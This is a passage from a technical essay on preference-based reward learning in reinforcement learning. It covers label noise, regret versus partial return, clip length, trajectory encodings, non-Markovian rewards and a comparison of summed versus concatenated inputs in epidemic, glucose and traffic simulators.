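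Real noise is rarely independent from step to step, because a stumble lowers the reward for a while. If the noise stays the same for ten steps at a time, the chances rise to 44% at 50 steps and 24% at 1,000.

These errors do less damage than the percentages suggest. In the example with independent noise, a clip with return x and another with return y are all the model has to go on when it guesses which came from the better trajectory. By the formula for the normal distribution, the log-odds that the first clip did are

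0.1 (x − y)

The Bradley-Terry model can produce exactly these odds by giving every step a tenth of its true reward. With enough pairs, training on inherited labels therefore recovers the true reward at a tenth of its scale, even though nearly a third of the labels mark the clip with the lower return as preferred.

This works because the two trajectories in the example differ only in their average reward. Suppose instead that a run goes very well for 900 steps and then fails badly. Most of its clips show good behaviour, but they all get the label of a bad run. Sampling more clips will not average out this error, and the network may learn to penalise whatever distinguishes the first 900 steps. Neither problem arises if a person judges the clips directly, as in OPRL.

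Ranking two trajectories in the wrong order mislabels every clip pair drawn from them. In the Hopper task, T-REX tolerated about 15% of trajectory pairs in the wrong order. It was also tested on eight Atari games with rankings from paid online workers, whose majority votes agreed with the true order for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. It still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where agreement was lowest at 59%, its score was almost zero.

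### Partial return and regret

Even a careful person may not judge a clip by the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues distinguish two ways of judging. The partial return is simply the clip's return, which the usual Bradley-Terry formula compares. The regret measures how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

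where V* is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from a state onwards. In the grid where each step costs 1, take two clips that start five steps from the goal. In one the agent moves two steps closer, in the other two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model gives each an even chance. The first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the logistic formula uses regret, with lower regret preferred, the first clip wins with a probability of 0.98.

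Adding a constant to every reward can also change regret, even when the clips have the same length and the difference between their partial returns stays the same. In the grid, adding 2 to every reward changes which actions are optimal, and this changes the regrets.

The two measures also differ when outcomes are random, because regret is then calculated from each action's expected result. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the win were 9. Someone who always prefers the higher partial return ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases, so their preferences between one-step clips cannot show whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the win is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, whether the gamble won or lost.

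In the delivery game, regret predicted people's preferences better than partial return did. The average loss on held-out human labels was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the three parts of the formula. Relative to a weight of 1 for partial return, the value of the end state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the start state −0.53. Participants apparently cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about what happened in it, and only partly allowed for a bad start. However, they had been taught the rewards beforehand, so the result may not apply to people whose goals nobody has specified.

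For whole trajectories in predictable tasks, comparing regrets is often the same as comparing returns. V*(end) is zero because no reward follows the end of an episode, and V*(start) cancels if both trajectories start in the same state.

Training with regret is harder because V* depends on the reward being learned, so it changes with every update. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues calculated the expected feature totals of 70 policies in advance and used them to approximate V* for each new reward. That calculation required a known grid. With only a fixed pool, the totals would have to be estimated from the recordings, and the estimates may be poor for behaviour the pool does not cover.

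The advantage of the regret model also shrinks with more labels. In a test on 100 random grids, each model learned from labels that followed its own assumption. With three labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy in 51 grids and the partial return model in 41. With 3,000 labels, the counts were 96 and 91. When each model learned from labels that followed the other's assumption, partial return did better than regret.

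### How long a clip should be

Knox and colleagues tested clips of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps on 30 random grids, with 3 to 3,000 simulated labels. Longer clips clearly helped the partial-return model when the labels had no noise, and helped it somewhat when the labels were noisy. Clip length made little difference to the regret model. The two models performed about equally well with 20-step clips and noiseless labels, probably because a longer clip shows more of the consequences of its early actions, which regret already counts through the value of the end state.

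Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, derive a limit on how far this helps. Their method trains a policy directly from labelled clips, without a reward model, and keeps collecting new behaviour. The bound concerns the error in estimating a policy's value from N recorded steps cut into clips of L steps. They assume that a person adds up the discounted rewards in a clip and then adds a guess about how well the policy will do afterwards, which may be wrong by up to ν. With probability at least 1 − δ,

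error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

where γ is the discount factor and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The square root grows with L because longer clips mean fewer clips, and so a less reliable average. The other term shrinks with L because the person's guess concerns a more distant future, which the discount makes less important. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, ν = 5 and N = 10,000, the bound works out as follows.

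| Clip length | Too few clips | Wrong guess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.00 | 5.19 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.94 | 2.54 |
| 35 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

The total is lowest at about 34 steps, or just over 40 with four times as many recorded steps. Assmus and colleagues found the same tendency in HalfCheetah, where the best length rose with the labelling budget. They tried lengths from 5 to 40 and six budgets. Their labels came from a simulated judge that used the actual rewards from the rest of each run, which someone watching only the clip would not know.

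The bound measures labelling effort by the number of steps watched. If the number of labels is fixed instead, N grows in proportion to L, the square root stays constant, and the bound always favours longer clips. The grid experiment fixed the number of labels, which may partly explain why longer clips did well there. In practice, longer clips take more time to label, and people may judge them less reliably. The bound does not account for this possible drop in reliability because ν does not depend on L. I would therefore use the bound to understand the trade-off and choose the clip length in a small trial with the people who will do the labelling.

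### Clips and trajectories of unequal length

Complete trajectories often differ in length, but much software for training networks expects inputs of one size. Each way of handling this affects the constant differently. The table compares trajectory A, which has 80 steps, with trajectory B, which has 50.

| Treatment | Shift when c is added to every reward |
|---|---|
| Sum over the real steps | 30c |
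| Pad B with 30 steps fixed at reward 0 | 30c |
| Pad B with 30 steps that the network scores | 0 |
| Cut A to 50 steps | 0 |
| Keep every fifth step of both | 6c |
| Divide each sum by its number of steps | 0 |

The labels can determine the constant only where the shift isn't zero.

Padding is safe for the sum if the padded steps count for exactly nothing. However, a network that receives a row of zeros will usually produce some score p for it, and 30 padded steps then add 30p to B. The score of any trajectory padded to 80 steps is

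sum of r + p (80 − L) = 80p + sum of (r − p)

and 80p cancels in the comparison. The labels therefore determine only how much better a real step is than padding. Subtracting p from every learned reward before training the policy gives the same result as padding with a fixed 0.

Truncation discards evidence, which may include the success or failure that ended the run. If people judged the full trajectory, their labels still reflect the missing part, and the model will attribute the preference to the part that remains. For instance, if people preferred trajectory A because it reached its goal at step 80, a model trained on only the first 50 steps will attribute the preference to those steps.

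Frame skipping covers a whole trajectory but drops most of its steps. It was necessary for T-REX on the racing game Enduro, where training on short clips produced a policy that scored no points. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of full trajectories, keeping every third to sixth frame, and the resulting policy scored 587, while the best recording scored 84. If every fifth step is kept, an event that lasts one step has a one-in-five chance of reaching the network. The learned rewards also tend to be about five times too large, because a fifth as many steps must account for the same preferences. Rescaling corrects the size of the rewards but does not recover the missed events.

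Comparing average rewards instead of summed rewards can reverse which trajectory ranks higher. If A earns 0.9 per step for 80 steps and B earns 1.0 per step for 50, A has the higher return, 72 to 50, but B has the higher average. Between clips of equal length, averaging changes only the scale of the learned reward. Between clips of unequal length, it removes any direct credit or penalty for duration, which also matters for the bias towards long responses in language models. If people preferred A because it kept earning reward for longer, a model that compares averages can fit that preference only by assigning higher rewards to whatever A happens to contain. Reinforcement learning then sums those rewards over the whole episode, although the model was never trained to get totals right.

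## Summing features, concatenating steps or scoring each step

Take a trajectory of T steps and write φ_t for the feature vector φ(s, a, s') of step t, which has d entries. The three basic encodings lead to these scores:

Summed: f(φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_T)

Concatenated: f(φ_1, φ_2, …, φ_T)

Per-step: r(φ_1) + r(φ_2) + … + r(φ_T)

Training fits f or r, which can be anything from a weighted sum to a neural network, using the Bradley-Terry model to compare the scores. More labels can't recover information that the encoding leaves out.

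The summed encoding keeps one total for each of the d features, but loses the order of the steps and which feature values occurred in the same step. It also loses the number of steps, T, unless one of the features is a constant 1, whose total is T. The input has d entries regardless of the trajectory's length, so trajectories of 80 and 50 steps fit the same model without padding.

The concatenated encoding keeps all the information in the features. Its input has T × d entries, and a network has separate weights for each of them, so it has to learn separately that critical cases are bad at step 10 and at step 11. If the same events happen one step later, the network receives a different input. The network also accepts only one trajectory length, so trajectories of other lengths need padding, cutting or skipped steps.

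Per-step scoring applies the same function r to every step, so labels about one moment of a run also affect the scores of similar moments elsewhere. Because r takes the d entries of one step at a time and the scores are then summed, the method works for trajectories of any length. The sum ignores the order of the transitions and any effect one step has on the value of another. The function r need not be a neural network. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree with about 20 leaves, which is small enough for a person to read in full.

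The table shows how many numbers f or r receives at once. The last row is for a simulated diabetes patient from the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

| Input | Summed | Concatenated | Per-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 epidemic features, 192 steps | 3 | 576 | 3 |
| Full epidemic state, 192 steps | 312 | 59,904 | 312 |
| Full patient state, 5,760 steps | 96 | 552,960 | 96 |

A first layer of 50 units would need 4,800 weights for the summed patient state and about 27.6 million for the concatenated one.

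### A cost for changing the rules

Consider the epidemic reward without the political penalty, and suppose infections are equal in all runs. Only the lockdown terms then matter:

r = −0.1 · s^1.5 / 4^1.5 − 0.02 · |change in s|

where s is the stage. The table compares runs of four steps. Each run was already at its first stage when the recording began, so the first step involves no change.

| Stages | Sum of stages | Stage cost | Cost of changes | Return |
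|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 0, 4 | 8 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| 0, 0, 4, 4 | 8 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2 | 8 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | −0.14 | 0 | −0.14 |

(In the simulator the stage moves by at most one per step, so the jumps between 0 and 4 are only for illustration. The run 1, 2, 3, 2 is possible.)

If the stage is the only feature, a summed encoding represents each of the four runs as the number 8. Every f then gives them the same score, however large the network, so the model predicts an even chance for each pair.

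Scoring each step from s alone does better because it can learn that stage 0 costs nothing, stage 2 costs 0.035 and stage 4 costs 0.1, which separates 2, 2, 2, 2 from 0, 4, 0, 4. But 0, 4, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 4, 4 both score 2r(0) + 2r(4), so it recovers the stage cost but not the cost of changes.

Scoring the pair (s, s'), the stages before and after a step, recovers both terms. The function can assign −0.18 to a jump from 0 to 4, −0.08 to a jump back, and −0.10 to staying at 4. The four steps of 0, 4, 0, 4 then add up to 0 − 0.18 − 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.44. Storing the previous stage as part of the state also works. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this to turn rewards that depend on a transition into ones that depend only on a state.

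Summing s and s' separately does not fix the summed encoding. For both 0, 4, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 4, 4, the stages before each step total 4 and the stages after each step total 8. The encoding has to take the absolute value of each change before summing. With s^1.5 and |change in s| as features, the totals are 16 and 12 for 0, 4, 0, 4, and 11.3 and 0 for 2, 2, 2, 2. Weights of −0.0125 and −0.02 then give the correct values, −0.44 and −0.14. This fix works only if the feature designer already suspects that people mind changes of stage.

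The political penalty is harder to anticipate because it depends on both whether the stage tightens and what share of the population is infected, critical or dead at that step. Suppose run A starts at stage 1, tightens to 2 while nobody is infected, and eases back to 1 at the next step, when the share is 0.5%. Run B starts at stage 2, eases to 1 while nobody is infected, and tightens to 2 at the next step, when the share is 0.5%. Both runs have one tightening, two changes, the same stage costs and the same total share, but A incurs the full penalty of 10 and B incurs none. Per-step scoring can learn this difference from the raw values because the tightening and the share belong to the same transition. A summed encoding needs a feature that combines them before the sum.

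### A limit on total insulin

The reverse failure occurs when people care about a total and not about the steps that make it up. Suppose a doctor compares treatment plans of two insulin doses each and minds only the amount by which the total exceeds 10 units. The doctor's score is

f(total) = −max(0, total − 10)

The plans (4, 4) and (6, 4) have totals of 8 and 10, so both score 0 and the doctor rates them equal. For per-step scoring to agree, r(4) + r(4) must equal r(6) + r(4), so r(4) = r(6). But then (6, 6) must also tie with (4, 4), although its total is 12 and its score is −2. So no function r of a single dose can fit these judgements. A summed encoding of the dose can easily fit them, since f only has to be flat up to 10 and fall after that.

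Training a per-step model on such labels still produces a reward. Suppose each of the three possible pairs receives the same number of labels, split in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the doctor's scores. The loss is then lowest when the model scores a dose of 6 about 0.9 lower than a dose of 4.

| Preference | Doctor | Best per-step fit |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) over (6, 4) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
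| (6, 4) over (6, 6) | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| (4, 4) over (6, 6) | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The learned reward penalises the larger dose even when the total is harmless, so a policy trained on it may give too little insulin. A test that only counts correct predictions on the two pairs where the doctor has a preference would not reveal this problem, because the learned reward ranks both pairs correctly.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some orderings of trajectories fit no Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current transition. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

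A preference is Markovian or not only relative to what the state records. If the state includes the insulin given so far, a reward for single steps can express the doctor's judgement:

r(total so far, dose) = f(total so far + dose) − f(total so far)

A dose of 6 then incurs no penalty at the start and a penalty of 2 after an earlier dose of 6. The running total can be computed from the recorded doses, so adding it to a fixed pool requires no new interaction. If a clip starts partway through a run, the total has to include the doses given before the clip, which a person who watches only the clip may not know about. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that judgements easily stop being Markovian when the expert knows more about the situation than the state contains.

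### Where the encodings overlap

Neither the summed encoding nor per-step scoring can express every score that the other can. Per-step scoring can express a penalty for changing stage when the features are s and s', which the summed encoding cannot, but it cannot express a limit on total insulin when the feature is the dose, and the summed encoding can.

Both contain every linear reward. If f(x) = w · x and r(φ) = w · φ, it makes no difference whether the weights apply before or after the sum. The overlap hardly extends beyond that. A score of two steps that belongs to both classes must satisfy

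f(φ_1 + φ_2) = r(φ_1) + r(φ_2)

for all feature values, and if the values vary continuously, the only continuous solutions are linear functions plus a constant.

When all trajectories have the same length, the concatenated encoding can represent everything the other two can, since a network can in principle sum the features or score each step itself. It may not learn to do so from a realistic number of labels, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' comparison of summed and concatenated features is relevant to that question.

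Neither the summed encoding nor per-step scoring can represent some preferences, such as those of a hospital manager who cares only about the highest share of critical cases in a run. The two-step runs (0.2%, 0%) and (0.1%, 0.1%) have different peaks but the same total, so summing the share gives them the same encoding. Per-step scoring must score (0.2%, 0.2%) and (0.2%, 0.1%) equally because their peaks are equal, which forces r(0.2%) = r(0.1%). But then (0.1%, 0.1%) also gets the same score, although its peak is half as high.

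A more general model first converts each step into a few learned numbers, adds those up, and applies another function to the totals:

f(g(φ_1) + g(φ_2) + … + g(φ_T))

This form covers the summed encoding, where g leaves the features unchanged, and per-step scoring, where g is r and f does nothing. It still ignores the order of the transitions. What else it can represent depends on how many numbers g produces. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) proves that M totals are enough to represent every continuous function of M numbers that ignores their order, and that fewer totals cannot represent some of these functions. For a run of 192 steps with one feature per step, the guarantee therefore requires 192 totals, as many numbers as the concatenated encoding would use. Some preferences, such as the insulin limit, need far fewer.

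Taking the maximum of each learned number over the steps, instead of the sum, solves the hospital manager's problem with a single number, but it makes totals harder to represent. According to *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021), a model that takes maxima needs at least M maxima to represent the sum of M values.

Some preferences cannot be captured by any encoding of trajectories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a case in which someone prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. The policies produce the same behaviour, so no comparison of trajectories could reveal the preference and no Markovian reward could express it.

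### Reading a reward for each step from a trajectory score

A linear f learned from totals can also score single steps, but a nonlinear f gives wrong results when applied to each step. For example, the doctor's f assigns 0 to a single dose of 6, so scoring the plan (6, 6) step by step would give 0 instead of −2. A policy trained on these scores could give 6 units at every step without penalty.

What does work is to score the trajectory up to each step and take the difference:

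reward of step t = F(first t steps) − F(first t − 1 steps)

When these rewards are summed, every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, which leaves F of the whole trajectory minus F of the empty one. The insulin reward with a running total is an example of this formula. It also shows the drawback, since the same dose of 6 earns 0 or −2 depending on what came before.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to train policies offline for goals that are nonlinear in several totals. It adds the running totals and the step number to the state so that both the reward and the policy can depend on them. If the goal is linear in the totals, the reward no longer depends on the running totals and the policy doesn't need them.

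The same method works for scores that are not functions of a sum. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, show that any function of a sequence of rewards can be turned into per-step rewards if the state stores enough information about earlier steps. Storing the whole history is always enough, but the state then grows with every step. Many useful scores need only one or two extra numbers in the state.

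| Score of the trajectory | What to remember | Reward for a new value x |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value | Largest so far, m | max(0, x − m) |
| Smallest value | Smallest so far, m | min(0, x − m) |
| Product | Product so far, p | px − p |
| Average | Sum S and number n so far | (S + x)/(n + 1) − S/n |

The first row corrects the hospital example. The manager now incurs a penalty only when the share of critical cases rises above its previous peak, and the penalty equals the amount above that peak.

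Nägele and colleagues tested the method on a simulated spacecraft that should land without ever going too fast. Policies trained with a penalty on the maximum speed consistently balanced speed and landing performance better than policies trained with a penalty on the squared speed at every step. A second test, on share portfolios, aimed for a high Sharpe ratio, which is the average gain divided by its standard deviation. Training on the exact score gave a ratio of 13.3 in the training years, against 10.5 for the usual step-by-step approximation, but in the test years the results were practically equal, at 0.51 and 0.53. They attribute this to overfitting. In both tests the score was known in advance and the policy could keep acting in the environment, so the results give little evidence about a score learned from labels on a fixed pool.

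A nonlinear score learned from complete runs also has to extrapolate to the totals of the first few steps, so the early differences may be meaningless. These errors cancel over a complete run, because a spurious gain at one step is offset by a loss later and the differences still sum to F of the whole run. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that moving reward between the steps of a trajectory leaves the optimal policies unchanged if each trajectory's total stays the same. The proof does not hold for policy training with a discount factor. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a spurious gain of 5 at step 10 that reverses at step 100 still has a net value of about 2.7 at the start, so the policy may learn to seek it.

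At every step, RUDDER's network predicts the final return, rather than scoring the trajectory so far as if it ended there. The reward is the change in that prediction, so an early action can receive credit for a benefit that arrives much later. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the ideal version of this reward depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, and in general is not Markovian. *RED*, a 2024 method for language models, rewards each piece of text by the change in an existing reward model's score when that piece is added.

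*S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the total score of a language model's response among its sentences, using shares that are never negative and add up to 1. The sentence rewards therefore sum exactly to the total, but none can have the opposite sign. If a response scores 8, a sentence with a mistake can get a small positive reward or zero, whereas taking differences between successive scores could give it a negative reward.

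If the state cannot hold extra memory, an approximation is needed. Bewley and colleagues estimate a return for every trajectory from the labels, spread it evenly over the steps, and then average over similar steps. Suppose trajectory A has a return of 10 and B a return of 0, each over ten steps. Eight of A's steps and two of B's fall into one leaf of the decision tree, and the other ten steps fall into another. Each of A's steps is assigned 1 and each of B's is assigned 0, so the first leaf gets a reward of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Under these rewards A has a return of 6.8 and B one of 3.2, which preserves their order but shrinks the gap from 10 to 3.6.

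Bewley and colleagues keep the simple rule of even spreading because an earlier study found it more robust than several sophisticated alternatives. The rule assumes that every step contributed equally, which Wirth and colleagues note is false in many domains. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) relaxes this assumption by training a reward model to reproduce an episode's return from a random sample of its steps. When the sample is a single step, the method reduces to even spreading.

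*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons of clips do not uniquely identify the reward of each step, and its method also trains on people's reasons for preferring a clip. For the epidemic, for instance, one reward could subtract 0.02 for every change of one stage in either direction, and another could subtract 0.04 for easing by one stage and nothing for tightening. Both give the same return to any run that ends at the stage where it started, because such a run has equally many steps up and down. Comparisons can therefore show which reward is right only if they include runs that end at a different stage from where they started.

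### Features, scale and discounting

With a linear reward, any nonlinearity in people's preferences has to be built into the features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that plays mini-golf with eight targets, which people may value in any order. A linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to each target, while a nonlinear score needs only the speed and angle of the shot. The paper fits such a score to comparisons with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that also estimates its own uncertainty. But the score takes features of the whole trajectory as input, which in a driving task might be the average speed and the smallest distance to another car. It therefore ranks trajectories, and turning it into a reward for single steps would require the running average and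 minimum from the table above.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) keeps the reward linear but learns additional nonlinear features from the comparisons, so a designer does not have to think of every feature beforehand.

Using the raw state avoids the need to design features, but it can make the learned reward less accurate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their own method, in which the questions are about invented feature totals, both with a small set of features written by a language model and with the raw state variables. They measured the result by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), the rank correlation between the orderings of the same trajectories under the learned and true rewards. For the two glucose rewards, the TAC fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07 when they switched to raw variables. The researchers explain that their method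 for choosing questions kept selecting pairs that differed in irrelevant variables. The drop is therefore partly due to poor questions and may be smaller when the pairs come from real recordings.

Normalisation changes the scale of the features and therefore what the weights mean. One common form maps the lowest total in the data to 0 and the highest to 1. The ranges in the following example are invented, and the last column holds the true epidemic weights.

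| Feature | Range of totals | Weight on normalised total | Weight on a single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical fraction | 0.1 to 0.9 | −8 | −10 |
| Severity | 10 to 110 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Changes of stage | 0 to 50 | −1 | −0.02 |

The weight for a single step is the normalised weight divided by the width of the range. Applying the normalised weights to raw steps without this division penalises severity 100 times too much and changes 50 times too much, and makes the weight on critical cases slightly too small. A feature's scale also affects how quickly a neural network learns it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues normalise their summed features but not their concatenated ones, so their comparison changes both the encoding and the normalisation.

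Subtracting the lowest total from each trajectory's total cancels in every comparison, because both trajectories change by the same amount. Subtracting an average from each step's features does not cancel when lengths differ, because the longer trajectory has it subtracted more times. For a linear reward with weights w and average features m, this lowers every step's reward by w · m. Comparisons between equally long clips cannot determine a per-step constant of this kind.

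Dividing by the length has a larger effect. Wirth and colleagues describe methods that group similar states into clusters and use the share of a trajectory's steps in each cluster as features. These shares depend on the trajectory's length, so they are not sums of any fixed feature of a state. One more step in a good cluster raises its share by 0.045 if 5 of the 10 steps so far were in it, but by only 0.005 if 50 of 100 were. The reward for the same step is therefore about nine times smaller late in the run.

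A discount factor γ makes a summed encoding sensitive to timing. *CRED* (2026), for example, defines its linear reward on the totals

φ_0 + γφ_1 + γ²φ_2 + …

With γ = 0.9, the stages 0, 4, 0, 4 total 6.5 and the stages 2, 2, 2, 2 total 6.9, whereas without discounting their totals were equal. This does not fix the lockdown example, because discounting adds information about when the strict stages came but not about the changes between stages. The run 4, 0, 4, 0 changes stage just as often as 0, 4, 0, 4, yet it totals 7.2. The steady run's total lies between the other two, so a linear score cannot rank it above both.

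Discounting also gives later steps less weight in the comparison. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the last step of a 192-step run counts 15% as much as the first. In the 5,760-step glucose task, the first 300 steps carry 95% of the weight, so later steps could barely affect the predicted preference. Wirth and colleagues report that all the methods in their survey that learn rewards from trajectory preferences set γ to 1, because the expert should not have to think about decay. Policy training can still use a discount, but it then optimises a somewhat different quantity from the one people compared.

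People may also discount some consequences faster than others. If an official discounts health by a factor of 0.99 per step and economic damage by 0.9, the weight of health relative to the economy grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step and is about ten times as large after 24 steps. A reward that depends only on the current transition cannot express this changing trade-off. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that adding one number per objective to the state solves this problem. Each number is a running product of discount ratios, which can be updated at every step without storing the history.

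## An experiment on summed and concatenated trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained networks with summed and with concatenated inputs on comparisons from three simulators. The network with concatenated inputs needed many more labels, although the encoding may be only part of the reason.

### Three simulators and one network

| Simulator | Controller's task | Steps | Numbers per observation |
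|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Set the lockdown stage | 192 | 312 |
| Glucose | Give insulin to a diabetes patient | 5,760 | 96 |
| Traffic | Drive a fleet of autonomous cars on a motorway | 300 | 50 |

Each simulator has two true rewards. In the epidemic simulator, they are the rewards with and without the political penalty. In the glucose simulator, a health reward penalises insulin use and blood glucose above or below about 139 mg/dL. The glucose penalty is 5.7 per step at 100 mg/dL and 25 at 70. A cost reward subtracts 0.32 for each unit of insulin and 0.13 for each step below 70 mg/dL. Both give −10¹³ if the patient dies. In the traffic simulator, one reward is the mean speed of all vehicles, and the other combines closeness to a target speed with penalties for short gaps between vehicles and harsh acceleration.

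To build the pool, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, saved copies of it during training and ran these copies in the simulator. They drew pairs of trajectories at random and labelled them using the true reward rather than human judgments. Their summed baseline is Learning To Rank Real Trajectories, and their concatenated baseline is Offline-RLHF.

Both baselines use a network that has two hidden layers of 64 tanh units and outputs a single number. A tanh unit maps any input to a value between −1 and 1. Training ran for 1,000 passes over the labels, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and no penalty on large weights. The researchers then calculated TAC on 500 trajectories. TAC is 1 if the learned and true rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

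### EARS and the result

The baselines were meant to test a new method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which learns a reward without any recordings. EARS starts with a structured conversation in which one language model plays both a stakeholder and a facilitator. The conversation produces a few reward features, written as Python functions, and a guess at the range of each feature's total over a run. For example, if the severity of a lockdown lies between 0 and 1 at each step, its total over 192 steps lies between 0 and 192.

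EARS then generates trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features; for example, one might have fewer critical cases and a stricter lockdown than the other. When the labels are noisy, EARS picks the pair on which an ensemble of ten networks disagrees most, much as OPRL does. Finally, it fits one weight to each feature.

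Averaged over five runs, EARS needed substantially fewer labels than Offline-RLHF, the concatenated network, and tended to match or beat Learning To Rank Real Trajectories, the summed network. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare each baseline only with EARS, but these results imply that the summed network learned more than the concatenated one from the same labels.

EARS also did well compared with having a language model write the reward directly, even though the language model had a detailed description of the true reward. With 2,000 noisy labels, EARS reached a TAC of 0.94 for the epidemic reward without the political penalty, against 0.58 for the language model, and 0.74 for the glucose health reward, against 0.21. The language model did better on the two simplest rewards, with 0.84 against 0.71 for glucose costs and 1.00 against 0.90 for mean traffic speed.

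In another test, a language model labelled the invented pairs after reading a description that a careful stakeholder could plausibly write. The TAC for the glucose health reward was 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward written directly from the same description. On the traffic reward with several terms, EARS did worse than writing the reward directly.

Much of EARS's success depends on its designed features. Replacing them with the raw observation variables lowered TAC even more in the epidemic tasks than in the glucose tasks. TAC appears to have dropped from 0.73 to −0.42 with the political penalty, and from 0.94 to about −0.05 without it. The minus signs are uncertain because they often vanish when text is copied from a PDF, but the drop would be large even if both values were positive. A TAC of −0.42 would mean that the learned reward puts about 71% of trajectory pairs in the wrong order.

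Learning To Rank Real Trajectories also uses raw observations, yet it sometimes matched EARS with designed features. Raw observations can therefore work, which fits the researchers' explanation that EARS chose poor questions when given raw variables. This explanation is only tentative, because the summed baseline also used a nonlinear network, while EARS fits a linear reward.

### How many weights the labels have to fit

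The two baselines have the same hidden layers, but the size of the first layer depends on the number of inputs. If the feature vector has as many entries as the observation, the first layers have these sizes:

| Simulator | Summed inputs | First-layer weights | Concatenated inputs | First-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 312 | 19,968 | 59,904 | 3.8 million |
| Glucose | 96 | 6,144 | 552,960 | 35.4 million |
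| Traffic | 50 | 3,200 | 15,000 | 960,000 |

The rest of the network has only 4,289 parameters, so in the glucose task the summed network has 10,433 parameters in total and the concatenated one has about 3,400 times as many. Including the action or the next state in the features would enlarge both inputs by the same factor.

With so many inputs, a model can fit the labels without learning anything general. Suppose the pool has 450 trajectories and none of their concatenated vectors is a weighted combination of the others, which is likely with at least 15,000 inputs. A simple weighted sum can then give the 450 trajectories any scores at all, including the scores of a completely random ranking. A weighted sum of 96 totals cannot, so if it fits hundreds of labels, it has probably found a real pattern. (A network on 96 totals is more flexible than a weighted sum, which makes this contrast less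 sharp in the actual experiment.)

For linear rewards, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive a bound that relates the error to the number of features. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Let Δ_i be the difference in feature totals between the two trajectories of pair i, w the true weights, and ŵ the weights that best fit n labels. Under some further conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

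√( average over i of [(ŵ − w) · Δ_i]² ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

The left side is the typical error in the predicted score difference for a labelled pair. The right side shrinks with more labels and grows with more features.

A linear score on concatenated steps has a separate weight for every feature at every step, so T × d replaces d in the bound. The next table gives the number of labels at which the square root on the right side of the bound falls to 0.5, with δ = 0.05.

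| Simulator | Summed | Concatenated |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 1,260 | 240,000 |
| Glucose | 396 | 2.2 million |
| Traffic | 212 | 60,000 |

These figures leave out the constant C, so they do not estimate how many labels the baselines needed. Their ratio is more informative, and it is close to the number of steps in a trajectory. On this bound, a concatenated linear model of the glucose task therefore needs over 5,000 times as many labels as a summed one. For comparison, a pool of 900 trajectories contains only 404,550 different pairs.

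The constant C can be very large. In the single-action bound, it is inversely proportional to the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, P(1 − P), at the largest possible score difference. If that difference is 10, the slope is 0.000045, which contributes a factor of about 22,000 to C. Trajectories of thousands of steps can differ by far more than 10. Zhu and colleagues give the trajectory bound in two forms, one that adds log(1/δ) to d and one that multiplies them. Multiplying would roughly triple the label counts in the table but barely change the ratios.

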